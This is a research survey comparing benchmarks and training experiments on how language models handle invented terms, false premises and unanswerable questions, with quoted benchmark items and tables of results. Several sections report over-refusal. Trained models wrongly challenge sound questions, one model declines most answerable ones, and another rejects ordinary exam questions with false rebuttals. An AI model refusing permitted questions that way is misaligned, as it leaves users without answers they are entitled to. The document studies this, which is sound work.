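GPT-OSS 20B readily made up meanings for PhantomBench's terms, but it declined 56 percent of the questions in *KGHaluBench*. The comparison is loose because the prompts differ, but it is a reason not to infer a model's general caution from one benchmark.

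### Invented terms as stand-ins for rare ones

The case for using invented concepts as a proxy for rare ones begins with the correlations already described, which are much stronger between invented and rare concepts than between invented and common ones. Jung and Gonen also compared how models abstain. They sorted abstaining replies into five types, such as expressing uncertainty, suggesting a similar term and asking for context, and measured the distance between two sets of replies as

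TVD = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|,

where p_k and q_k are the shares of type k in each set. If 60 percent of one set express uncertainty and 40 percent suggest a similar term, while the other set splits evenly, the distance is 0.1. Zero means identical shares and 1 means no overlap. The median distance across eight models was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts, and more than 0.4 between either of these and common concepts.

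This is good evidence that models treat rare and invented concepts alike, as we would expect. PhantomBench counts a concept as rare if it appears at most 15 times in Dolma, so a model trained on similar data has had almost as little training on a rare concept as on an invented one.

The similarity is also a problem. "I don't know that term" is a good reply to both invented terms and obscure real ones, but "that term doesn't exist" is wrong when the term is real. Models seem to detect unfamiliarity, and the closer the resemblance, the less reason there is to think that they detect non-existence. Detecting unfamiliarity should help a user who asks about an obscure disease, and it supports transfer from invented terms to unfamiliar topics in general, but it doesn't support transfer to familiar topics that people are wrong about.

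### Why a familiar mistake is different

The limit follows from a distinction that *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes between hallucination and factuality. It defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it has been given, and factuality as correctness about the world. A model hallucinates when it describes an invented bookstore in Hong Kong, because nothing in its training data supports the description. But when it repeats a widespread myth, it may be accurately reproducing that data. Bang and colleagues point out that abstaining when uncertain prevents hallucination but adds no factual knowledge.

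Models can also be confident in their mistakes. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, studied wrong answers that a model gives with more confidence than it has in its average correct answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B on a trivia test, these made up between 21 and 78 percent of all errors, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Models refused to answer these questions less often than others they got wrong, even after training to reject questions they had answered incorrectly. This is partly true by definition, since a model that refuses when it is unsure will refuse less when it is sure. But Xu and colleagues also trained models on synthetic data and found that confident errors increased when the false information was more frequent and more consistent, as it is with popular myths.

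Web search probably widens the difference. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with search often abstain on invented terms, likely because the search finds nothing. When a user asks about a myth, the search will return many pages about it, including some that repeat it as fact.

### Invented concepts and false relations side by side

*Prudent Silence or Foolish Babble?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had combined invented concepts and false premises years earlier in one benchmark, UnknownBench. The benchmark has three sets of questions, each with sound questions as controls. One set contains questions about invented things ("What is the capital city of Eprurg?"). Another is FalseQA, Hu and colleagues' collection of false-premise questions, such as "Name a reason why human blood is colorless?" The third consists of real search queries with a noun replaced by an invented word, so that a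 question about the orange stuff on sushi becomes one about the orange stuff on "my Wazzasoft".

GPT-4, the best of the 11 models, refused 65 percent of the unanswerable questions and 12 percent of the answerable ones. Liu and colleagues pooled these rates across all three sets, so the results don't show whether models refused invented concepts more often than false relations. The researchers also asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Most models gave higher ratings on answerable questions, but the researchers drew no conclusion about whether invented concepts and false relations lowered confidence equally.

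*R-Tuning* (2023) tests false premises and invented concepts separately. It trained models on ordinary questions to add that they were unsure when they lacked the knowledge to answer. LLaMA-7B then refused 97 percent of FalseQA's false-premise questions and 99 percent of questions about invented concepts, compared with 18 and 21 percent after ordinary training. These results suggest a general skill, but general caution could also explain them, because this part of the study included no sound questions.

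A more recent experiment, by Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), has the missing controls. *Stick to What You Know* starts from the idea that models learn to bluff when their training answers contain facts they don't know. The team broke each training answer into claims and asked the model five questions about each claim before training it. They removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently, and replaced the whole answer with a refusal if too little was left. They then trained one version of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, on the original answers and another on the edited ones, and tested both on UnknownBench with equal numbers of sound and unanswerable questions.

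They report recall R, the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and precision P, the share of its refusals that are correct. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of sound questions that it wrongly refuses is R × (1 − P) / P. For false relations before the edits, that is 56.6 × 0.169 / 0.831, or about 11.5 percent. The same calculation gives the rest of the last column:

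| Type of question | Correct refusals, original → edited answers | Wrongful refusals, original → edited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concepts | 43.9% → 66.3% | 11.7% → 26.6% |
| Real queries with an invented word | 50.7% → 79.1% | 24.2% → 47.3% |
| False relations | 56.6% → 64.1% | 11.5% → 22.5% |

On invented concepts, correct refusals rose by 22 points and wrongful ones by 15, so the model got better at telling invented concepts from real ones. On false relations, correct refusals rose by less than 8 points and wrongful ones by 11, so the model became more cautious but slightly less accurate overall. These results come from one small model and one method, but they fit the idea that training a model to respect the limits of its knowledge mainly helps with things it has never heard of. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, the score rose only from 54.4 to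 55.5, though the model could not benefit from refusing because it had to pick an answer.

Even FalseQA's false premises differ somewhat from what real users get wrong. Its writers made them up on purpose, and hardly anyone believes, for example, that human blood is colorless.

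## CREPE, (QA)² and Syn-(QA)²: real questions and generated ones

Testing models on premises that people believe requires questions asked in earnest. CREPE takes these from Reddit, and (QA)² takes them from a search engine. Real questions with false premises are scarce and slow to label, so other teams generate questions by changing one part of a true fact from a database. Several models have answered both kinds, so researchers can check whether results on generated questions hold for real ones.

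### Questions from Reddit

CREPE's questions come from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Yu and colleagues kept questions and comments with many upvotes and labeled 8,466 questions, of which 2,202 (26 percent) have a false premise. The 3,004 test questions all date from the second half of 2019.

One user asked why people don't get badly burned in saunas "if water has to be 100 to become steam", but water vapor exists at many temperatures. Another asked what uses the missing space on a one-terabyte disk, which shows up as about 930 gigabytes. No space is missing. The manufacturer counts a trillion bytes, while the computer divides them into units of 1,073,741,824 bytes and gets 931. Both users had noticed something real but explained it wrongly.

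Many of the premises are unstated. A user who asks how martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking their hands assumes that the blocks are strong, and the top comment explains that they aren't. In a sample of 50 false premises, 22 percent concerned unstated properties like the blocks' strength, and another 22 percent were mistaken links between facts.

The annotators did not need to be experts, because they read each question with its most upvoted comment and judged whether the comment pointed out a false premise. If it did, they wrote down the premise and a correction. Two people worked on each question independently, and others settled disagreements by majority vote. This method keeps annotation costs low, and a popular correction suggests that other readers also thought the user held the belief.

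It also makes the labels depend on the commenters. The comment about the disk has the right explanation but gives a terabyte as 0.93 tebibytes, when it is 0.91. A question counts as sound if the top comment raises no objection to it. For example, someone asked why things look darker when wet, and the top comment didn't mention that some things look darker when dry.

To see how well people could reproduce the labels, Yu and colleagues gave 186 questions to new workers and scored their answers by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the two labels. Workers who read the top comment scored 85.1, those who had to research the question online scored 70.9, and random guessing scored 47.8. Among the workers who researched online, about 43 percent of errors came from ambiguity or from disagreement over whether a premise mattered enough to correct, and another 23 percent came from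 websites that contradicted one another. A model can therefore lose points on CREPE for questions on which reasonable people disagree.

The measured share of false premises also depends on who labels the questions. Yu and colleagues mention another team that found only 10 percent on the same forum, because it left out premises that commenters had only partly rejected. Wang and colleagues estimated 13 percent for chatbot logs, using labels on which two annotators agreed 85 percent of the time. Experts make these mistakes too. Yu and colleagues checked 48 unanswerable questions that language researchers had asked about papers in their own field, and a quarter had false premises. One researcher asked how many annotators had worked on a dataset that a program had built.

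### Questions from a search engine

(QA)², which Najoung Kim and colleagues published in 2023, contains 602 search queries, half with false premises and half with sound ones. One of them is "Where was the Titanic built Southampton". The Titanic was built in Belfast but left from Southampton on its only voyage, so the mistake is easy to understand. It is hard to tell how firmly the user believed it, because the query has no punctuation and "Southampton" may be a guess the user wanted to check.

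The even split is a design choice. Yu and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a large collection of Google queries, have a false premise by their definition. They think the rate is low because the dataset's creators filtered it heavily. At that rate, someone would have to read more than 6,000 questions to find 300 with false premises.

### Changing one fact

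*Syn-QA2* (Daswani, Sawant and Kim, 2024) instead uses 1,812 pairs of generated questions. The questions in each pair differ only in one name, and only one question has a false premise.

For example, the database Wikidata records that the Indian actor Imran Khan is a relative of the actor Aamir Khan, which gives the triple ⟨Imran Khan, relative of, Aamir Khan⟩. A program looks for someone similar to Imran Khan by counting shared entries, such as occupation, sex and place of birth. It skips the fact if nobody is similar enough. Here it finds Ranbir Kapoor, who is also an actor. It then puts both names into a template:

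- "What is the familial connection between Imran Khan and Aamir Khan?"
- "What is the familial connection between Ranbir Kapoor and Aamir Khan?"

The answer to the first question is that Imran is Aamir's nephew. The second has no such answer if Kapoor and Khan really aren't related, so the researchers checked each pair by hand. They kept 1,165 of 1,953 candidates, so about 40 percent of the swaps had failed to produce a false premise.

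The other 647 pairs come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. For these, the program replaces a name with a similar one from a document that HotpotQA includes as a distraction. In one case, it replaces an American public health doctor with another.

Both questions have the same wording, so a model can't use it to tell which is sound. But probably nobody has ever believed that these two actors are related, so nobody has written a correction. As Daswani and colleagues point out, texts rarely state that a relation does *not* hold. A model has to infer this from the absence of any mention, whereas a popular myth often has pages devoted to debunking it.

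*KG-FPQ* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) varies how close the false premise is to the truth. For example, John Lennon died in New York City. Replacing New York with Liverpool gives "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?", which is wrong but plausible, because Liverpool is also a city and the database links it to Lennon. Replacing New York with the Mona Lisa, which is not a place and has no close link to Lennon, gives a category mistake much like the items in BullshitBench.

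The six grades between these extremes depend on how many links separate the false answer from Lennon in the database and how much the false answer has in common with the true one. Zhu and colleagues applied all six to 14,860 facts in both yes-or-no and open formats, producing 178,320 false-premise questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original questions, a program swapped in the false answers, and the researchers reviewed the results.

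The four sets compare as follows. The last row is an estimate from the examples, not a measurement.

| | CREPE | (QA)² | Syn-(QA)² | KG-FPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the question? | Reddit users | Search-engine users | A program, from templates and existing questions | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, edited by a program |
| Did the asker believe the premise? | Usually | Probably | No asker | No asker |
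| Share of false premises | 26% | 50% | 50% | 86% |
| Sound controls | Other questions from the forum | Other queries | The same question with the true name | The same question with the true answer |
| Typical wording | Chatty, premise often unstated | Short, sometimes ungrammatical | Formulaic, premise explicit | Fluent, premise explicit |
| Is the error common in training text? | Often | Sometimes | Almost never | Rarely |

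### When generated questions were harder

Daswani and colleagues found that generated questions about false relations were harder for models than real ones, even though the odd terms in nonsense might be expected to make it easier to spot. They showed models four example questions, then asked whether each new question contained a false premise, a task where guessing would be right half the time. They also had two of the models answer 200 of the generated questions, half of which had no false premise, and judged by hand whether the answers were acceptable.

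| Model | Detection, (QA)² | Detection, Wikidata pairs | Detection, HotpotQA pairs | Acceptable answers, Wikidata | Acceptable answers, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 60% | 67% | 89% | 66% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49% | 50% | 50% | 79% | 52% |

GPT-4 scored 14 points lower on the Wikidata pairs than on real queries, and 7 points lower on the HotpotQA pairs. Llama 2's results are not useful for this comparison, because it labeled nearly every question as having a false premise. The researchers tested three other models on the generated pairs only. GPT-3.5 scored 62 percent on Wikidata and 46 on HotpotQA, Google's PaLM 2 scored 40 and 14, and Flan-T5 scored 49 and 48. Asking the models to explain their reasoning did not help much.

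These models are long out of date, and the finding is based on GPT-4 alone. Detection scores also poorly predict how a model answers. GPT-4 identified false premises in the Wikidata pairs only slightly better than chance, yet 89 percent of its answers to such questions were acceptable. Daswani and colleagues suggest that models struggle with a question inside another question; Flan-T5, for example, answered "No" when asked whether a question was a question.

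Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that synthetic questions are easy. The question about Kapoor and Khan contains no invented term that would signal a problem, so a model needs information about both actors' families to detect it.

### Obscurity, wording and plausibility

Real and generated questions differ in at least three ways that could affect difficulty, and (QA)² and Syn-(QA)² differ in all of them at once.

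GPT-4 probably had much of its trouble because the facts were obscure. When Daswani and colleagues gave it search results, its detection score rose to 77 percent on the Wikidata pairs and 76 percent on the HotpotQA pairs, slightly above its score on (QA)² without search. This test used a different prompt and only 120 pairs from each set, but we would expect a large gain from search if the model lacked the facts.

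The effect of wording is less clear. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, found that generated questions were generally more specific and technical, while real users' questions were often vague. A specific question states its premise, which should make the premise easier to check. But templates such as "What is the familial connection between" are stilted, and a model might treat the odd style as a sign that it is being tested. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to write questions with the same false premises in both styles.

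Some datasets already mix real and generated questions. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses 6,914 false-premise conversations, because an existing set of 200, which others had drawn from CREPE, was too small. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the new ones, using some of the 200 as examples. The larger set is based on real users' mistakes, but Claude wrote nearly all of its questions, so the source alone no longer shows whether anyone held the false belief in a given question.

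KG-FPQ provides the best evidence on plausibility, because only the false answer changes between versions of a question. Zhu and colleagues also tried to control for missing knowledge by testing a model on a false premise only if it had first confirmed the true fact. On yes-or-no questions about films and other works of art, ten models correctly answered "No" to 70 percent of the most plausible false premises (a linked answer of the right kind) and 88 percent of the least plausible (an unlinked answer of the wrong kind). The difference was much smaller on open questions, which took the premise for granted. The eight models that answered these resisted 48 percent of the most plausible premises and 55 percent of the least plausible.

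The models ranked in nearly the same order on the most and least plausible premises, with a rank correlation of 0.95 in Zhu and colleagues' figures for the open questions. This supports the weakest form of transfer, in which only rankings carry over, though a general readiness to object could again explain it. Llama 2 13B was by far the best of the eight, resisting 88 percent of even the most plausible premises, but it also did much worse than chance when asked to confirm true facts. Every question in this comparison came from the same generator, so the correlation doesn't show that the ranking would hold for real users' questions.

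### Newer models on the same questions

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested five newer models on all three sets, using only the Wikidata pairs from Syn-(QA)². The models answered without search or special instructions. The first number in the table is the percentage of false premises that a model clearly corrected (a grade of 4 or 5). The second is the percentage of sound questions that it wrongly challenged (a grade of 1 or 2).

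| Model | (QA)² | Syn-(QA)² | CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84 / 2 | 76 / 8 | 71 / 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 / 15 | 44 / 21 | 43 / 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45 / 16 | 60 / 31 | 19 / 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 / 10 | 73 / 37 | 24 / 2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 36 / 19 | 65 / 57 | 32 / 2 |

Most of the small models corrected a much larger share of false premises in generated questions than in real ones. Qwen corrected 73 percent of those in Syn-(QA)² and 24 percent of those in CREPE, but it also challenged 37 percent of the sound questions in Syn-(QA)². OLMo challenged 57 percent of the sound questions, so it barely distinguished true relations from false ones. These models seem to challenge obscure relations even when they are true, but they rarely challenge a premise in a Reddit question.

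A set of generated questions without controls would therefore give a misleading ranking. Among the small models, Gemma corrected the fewest false premises on Syn-(QA)² and the most on CREPE. The rankings still differ after subtracting wrongful challenges from corrections, because Qwen and Llama then lead the small models on Syn-(QA)² and come last on CREPE. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and Gemini is well ahead on every set, but these results show how relying on generated questions could lead to the wrong choice between similar models.

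Gemini's results are more like GPT-4's. The difference between its corrections and its wrongful challenges was 82 points on (QA)² and 68 on Syn-(QA)², so it too found the generated relations harder than real search queries. CREPE came out at 71. (Gemini 3 Flash also graded all the replies, including its own, though Wang and colleagues found that its grades agreed well with those of three graduate students.)

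With web search, Gemini corrected 89 percent of the false premises in Syn-(QA)², up from 76 percent, with almost no increase in wrongful challenges. Its correction rates stayed at 84 percent on (QA)² and 71 percent on CREPE, so Syn-(QA)² now had the highest rate of the three. This is strong evidence that the generated questions were hard because they were obscure, and that CREPE's Reddit questions are hard for some other reason.

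Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in 2022. A small classifier trained on the questions alone scored 66.9 on CREPE. It scored 66.3 when also given Wikipedia passages, and 75.6 when given the top Reddit comment instead. When it missed a false premise, the retrieved passages were usually off topic, or on topic but not about the premise. An article on steam, for instance, may not explain why saunas don't burn people. Irrelevant passages can even make a model's answers worse. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini four retrieved passages per question, it corrected only 52 percent of CREPE's false premises. Some of the remaining errors probably come from disagreement about the labels, which more searching won't fix.

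Telling a model to look for the problem doesn't help much either. When Wagner asked Qwen 2.5 7B directly whether CREPE's questions were sound, it gave the sound ones an average score of 0.93 and those with false premises 0.84. Methods that read a model's internal activations also have trouble with CREPE. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports an F1 of 59 to 62 percent for one such method on CREPE, compared with 71 to 79 percent on SelfAware.

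Reasoning affected Gemma's performance differently on generated and real questions. With reasoning switched on, Gemma corrected 64 percent of the false premises in Syn-(QA)², up from 44, and wrongly challenged 13 percent of the sound questions, down from 21. Its results barely changed on (QA)², and on CREPE its corrections fell from 43 to 35 percent. Gemma is a small model, but Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also found in *AbstentionBench* that the effect of reasoning depends on the questions. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24 percent on average across their 20 datasets, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on (QA)², though not overall.

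## FalseQA and later training experiments

Researchers have to run training experiments to find out whether training on one kind of question helps with another, because models' scores alone can't show this. In 2023, Hu and colleagues trained models on FalseQA, their collection of made-up questions such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" They concluded that models already have the knowledge to reject false premises, and that a little training gets them to use it. If this is also true of real users' misconceptions, a little training on made-up questions would also improve how models handle those.

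### Questions written to be obviously wrong

Twenty people wrote FalseQA's 2,365 false-premise questions. They started from prompts such as "tennis" or "software" and had to spread their questions over eight kinds of error. Some questions give a thing a property it lacks ("How long has the Sun been transparent?") or an action it can't perform ("How far can a fish walk on the street?"). Others contradict themselves ("How to sit down while walking?") or ask for an item past the end of a list, such as China's 50th largest province. The writers also explained each false premise and answered the matched questions, whose premises were true.

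Hu and colleagues required the false premises to be obvious because they wanted questions that anyone could reject from general knowledge. They considered collecting questions from real text but decided against it, partly because a false premise that fooled the person asking is hard for other people to spot. But requiring the premises to be obviously false excludes natural misconceptions almost by definition.

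Their best model was MACAW, a question-answering system with 11 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, or further training on a small dataset, it objected to only 8.7 percent of the false premises. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,187 pairs of questions and kept 687 other pairs for the test. The model learned to begin each reply with "tricky question" and explain the problem, or with "true question" and answer.

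During training, a number called the loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and a program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The label is only two words long, while the explanation averages about twelve, so the label has little influence on the ordinary loss. Hu and colleagues therefore added a second, yes-or-no loss for the label alone, with equal weight:

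L = L_reply + L_label

This raised accuracy on an even mix of sound and false-premise questions from 83.6 to 87.1 percent. The gain came entirely from wrongly flagging fewer sound questions, about 15 percent instead of 24. The model caught slightly fewer false premises, 88.8 percent instead of 90.7.

### Ordinary exam questions

The fine-tuned model also began to object to ordinary science exam questions, and its answers to them got worse. Hu and colleagues fixed much of this by mixing just 80 ordinary questions into the training so that the model would keep answering them well, a method called replay. The answer score in the table measures how closely the model's answers match the reference answers. The rates for matched sound questions are calculated from the published accuracy.

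| MACAW 11B | False premises caught | Matched sound questions wrongly flagged | Exam questions wrongly flagged | Answer score on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.7% | about 1% | 0% | 55.0 |
| After FalseQA | 88.8% | 14.6% | 12.6% | 32.3 |
| After FalseQA with replay | 85.6% | 12.2% | 1.4% | 49.1 |

(The paper's introduction gives the share of false premises caught as 86.7 percent, but that is the overall accuracy.)

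Replay nearly eliminated the false alarms on exam questions but hardly changed those on FalseQA's sound questions. The 80 replayed questions came from the same collection as the exam questions in the test, so the model could learn that exam questions are safe without getting better at checking premises. The 1.4 percent false alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would wrongly challenge real users, whose questions don't look like either set.

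Even with replay, the model rebutted six exam questions in all three training runs. Hu and colleagues argue that a person might reasonably rebut them too. That defense is fair for the question of why volcanoes "are considered constructive", since most people think of them as destructive, although they also build new land. The other rebuttals are harder to defend. When asked which planet is fourth from the Sun, the model objected that the fourth planet is the Moon. It denied that carnivores depend on plants, although they eat animals that eat plants. It also denied that sprouting plants respond to gravity, on the grounds that "Plants are not animals".

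A model that rejects whatever sounds odd will wrongly reject some of these exam questions because they contain facts that sound odd. It will also miss natural misconceptions, which are false beliefs that sound sensible.

The model's other explanations also suggest that it had partly learned a formula. It replied that canes "are plants, not animals" and that clocks are "not biological", and this kind of reply is a good way to reject many of FalseQA's questions. It labeled a question about whether a spider's shell helps it breathe as tricky, but then explained that the shell doesn't help, as though spiders had shells. In a random sample of ten false-premise questions, it missed only "Why can't lithium burn?", replying that lithium is a metal. Of the ten, that is probably the one someone would most likely ask in earnest.

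### Does training only activate knowledge?

Hu and colleagues' first evidence for activation comes from comparing trick questions with direct ones. They published five examples, each tried on five models that had not yet trained on FalseQA. Every model accepted every false premise, but 21 of the 25 replies to direct questions about the same facts were correct. The other four replies count against the paper's description of the models as having the knowledge they need. Three models accepted that Edison had developed software even when asked directly, and MACAW answered "Yes" to "Do tigers lay eggs?"

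A better argument is that 1,187 pairs of questions are far too few to teach the facts behind hundreds of unrelated test questions. If the model rejects those, it must have learned most of the relevant facts before this training. Some of its success could still come from the formula. The researchers acknowledge that they did not investigate how many of the remaining errors came from missing knowledge.

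The strongest evidence for activation is more recent. In *AbstentionOPSD* (November 2026), Li and Gu trained models on a single arithmetic problem. The task is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate is missing. Qwen 3 4B, a small reasoning model, often identifies such gaps while reasoning, then makes up the missing number and answers anyway.

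The method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy receives an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. The student copy receives only the problem. The student writes 32 attempts, and at each step a program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next word v:

D = Σ p_student(v) × ln(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v))

Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.9 to a word that begins a guess and 0.1 to a word that begins an abstention, while the teacher gives 0.5 to each. Then D is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the copies agree, D is zero. The program averages D over each attempt and adjusts the student to reduce it. After ten adjustments, the student abstains without the instruction.

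Li and Gu trained the model on a payphone problem with a missing rate, then tested it on 744 other problems in mathematics, history and science. Correct abstentions rose from 47 to 86 percent, while correct answers to sound problems fell from 91 to 87 percent. With the instruction but no training, the model correctly abstained on 75 percent. When Li and Gu trained it on the same payphone problem with the rate restored, it abstained on only 46 percent, so the gain came from the missing information rather than from practice with payphone problems.

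They also checked whether training had improved detection and found that it hadn't. A probe separated answerable from unanswerable problems with an average AUROC of 0.957 before training and 0.955 after. But when the model's reasoning had identified a gap in a problem, it answered anyway 42.7 percent of the time before training and 4.5 percent after. GPT-5.4 showed the same fault on BullshitBench, so this kind of training might help there too.

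But noticing a missing rate takes no knowledge beyond the problem itself. Li and Gu acknowledge that their method won't fix factual errors that the instructed copy also misses. If both copies repeat the same myth, they give nearly the same probabilities, so D in the formula is close to zero and the student has nothing to learn.

So we should expect activation to work for false premises that a model rejects when asked about them directly. These include most category mistakes and many false relations between well-known things, such as Zuckerberg and Google. Models have a lot of room to improve here, because those in Zhu and colleagues' experiment often accepted false premises about facts they had already confirmed. Activation could also help with a myth if the model has learned the correction.

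Training a model to rebut false premises can't supply a fact that the model never learned, such as one about an event after its training data ends. With an invented term, training can at most get the model to act on the term's unfamiliarity. A model that has learned to rebut may also reject a half-true premise entirely when it should only qualify it.

Results on real users' questions suggest that many of their premises are difficult in this way. When Wagner asked Qwen 2.5 7B outright whether CREPE's questions were sound, it rated those with false premises almost as highly as the rest. This task is harder than answering Hu and colleagues' direct questions, which identify the suspect premise. Qwen might do better if asked "Do power plants store current?", but in a real conversation nobody points out the premise, so the model has to find it.

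### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning is another way to teach abstention. The model generates several replies to a question, a scoring rule scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The result depends heavily on the scoring rule.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small Qwen models on TimeQA, a set of questions about dates, each paired with a document to read. One question is who the actress Anna Karina was married to from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o answered Pierre Fabre, although Karina had divorced in 1965 and had no husband in those years. Someone could easily get those dates wrong, so the question is closer to a natural misconception than most FalseQA questions are.

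Their scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct abstention and up to 2 for a correct answer. It gives nothing for a wrongful abstention or an answer to an unanswerable question. In the easier half of TimeQA, only 12.4 percent of the questions are unanswerable. Consider a model that can't tell which ones they are. If it always abstains, it earns 0.124 points per question on average. If it always answers, and has a chance q of being right when an answer exists, it earns

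0.876 × 2 × q

points, ignoring partial credit. This is the better strategy whenever q is above about 7 percent, so guessing nearly always pays. If half the questions are unanswerable, always abstaining earns 0.5 and always answering earns q, so guessing pays only when the model is right more than half the time. This probably explains what happened when Zhou and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable questions to 50 percent, and the model began to abstain on everything.

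The models' learned abstention did not generalize well. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, but it also wrongly abstained on 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it answered almost everything, abstaining on only 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones.

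Ordinary fine-tuning worked better for the 7-billion-parameter model, but mainly on a task similar to the training task. On SQuAD 2.0, which also gives the model a passage to read, correct abstentions rose from 193 to 1,062 and wrongful ones from 19 to 330. On HellaSwag, which asks how everyday situations continue, correct abstentions rose by 26 and wrongful ones by 90. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, correct abstentions rose by 25 and wrongful ones by 32.

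*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses a scoring rule that discourages unnecessary abstention. A model loses a point if it says "I don't know" to an answerable question. For an unanswerable one, it gets 0.3 points for saying so, or a full point if it also correctly explains the problem, as judged by a second model. Abstaining with a good explanation therefore earns a positive score on average only if the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. Adding the penalty reduced the share of answerable questions that the trained model wrongly declined from 36 to 20 percent, but it also reduced correct abstentions from 82 to 68 percent.

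Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on about 4,600 worked examples from a dozen datasets, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, some of which had no solution. On their own test, correct abstentions rose from 9 to 68 percent, and the share of unanswerable questions with a correct explanation rose from under 1 to 55 percent. Wrongful abstentions barely increased, from 19 to 20 percent.

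Those gains are large, but the test draws on the same datasets as the fine-tuning, including FalseQA and (QA)². The result therefore isn't evidence of transfer to real users' questions, even though (QA)² consists of real search queries.

The model also improved on two benchmarks that it had not trained on. On SelfAware, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 82 to 91 percent, but Liang and colleagues didn't report wrongful abstentions there. On Abstain-QA, which has questions in three areas, the gains were uneven:

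| Part of Abstain-QA | Correct abstentions | Wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| People, places and other entities, some obscure | 35.8% → 60.6% | 8.6% → 12.0% |
| Carnatic music (a South Indian tradition) | 39.7% → 45.5% | 35.4% → 38.9% |
| Widely taught school and university subjects | 15.0% → 14.6% | 4.6% → 2.6% |

The model got much better at abstaining on questions about particular people and things, but not on those about familiar subjects. Becker and colleagues' training similarly helped more with invented concepts than with false relations. If this pattern holds generally, transfer to misconceptions is less likely, since many misconceptions concern familiar subjects.

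Abstention may also be the wrong goal for such questions. In one example, Liang and colleagues ask whether an apple tree gives us bananas or oranges. Their trained model declines to choose and explains that neither option fits, while the other models answer "Apple". The researchers count that answer as a failure because it changes the question without saying so. But someone who was really confused about apple trees would learn what they needed from either reply.

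### More abstention or better abstention?

A model can raise its rate of correct abstention by declining more questions of every kind. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested for this in *DECLINECRAFT* with 1,000 generated questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could consult passages from an older copy of a Minecraft wiki, which contains the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 concern things the wiki documented only later.

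One of the models was Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen 2.5 3B trained to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise abstain. It correctly abstained on 89.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 percent for the original Qwen. But it attempted only 43.6 percent of the 700 answerable questions, declining about 395. Failed searches can explain only a small share of these refusals, since the search normally found the right passage for 91 percent of the answerable questions.

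Thakur and colleagues compared Trust-Align 3B, its 7B version and Abstain-R1 with ordinary models. At each rate of attempting answerable questions, they looked for the highest rate of correct abstention among the ordinary models. The three models tuned to abstain were on or near that limit, but not clearly beyond it. Their tuning had shifted the balance between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off. Gemma 4 31B, which had no such tuning, correctly abstained on 83.3 percent of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7 percent of the answerable ones. It is about ten times as large, so this isn't a fair comparison of training methods, but it does show that a model can abstain well without declining so many answerable questions.

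The same benchmark shows a risk of teaching models to rebut. Minecraft added copper horse armor after the period covered by the models' documents. When asked how much protection it gives, Qwen 3 32B replied that it is "not a recognized item in the game" and therefore gives none. The armor is real, so this was a false challenge. Thakur and colleagues rightly don't count such denials as correct abstentions. But FalseQA trains models to give this type of reply, and its questions don't teach them to distinguish things that don't exist from things that are merely new.

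General caution probably also explains much of *R-Tuning*'s success on FalseQA. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, used the same method to train Llama 3 8B on simple factual questions. The model then correctly answered only 10.8 percent of Google queries from Natural Questions, down from 37.1 percent before training.

An and Xu's own method did better, with 21.7 percent correct. It samples ten answers to each question and groups them by meaning. The model gets one reward for labeling an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten agree, or "unsure" if fewer do, and a separate reward for being right. This is a sensible way to discourage guesses, which tend to vary. But a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in all ten answers, and would then get the first reward for labeling it "sure".

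### The missing experiment

The table lists what each study trained on and tested. The last column matters most, because success on another set of constructed questions is not evidence of transfer to natural misconceptions.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Did the test use real users' questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | FalseQA, plus 80 exam questions | Other FalseQA questions; exam questions | No |
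| Zhou and colleagues | TimeQA | TimeQA, SQuAD 2.0, HellaSwag, MMLU | No |
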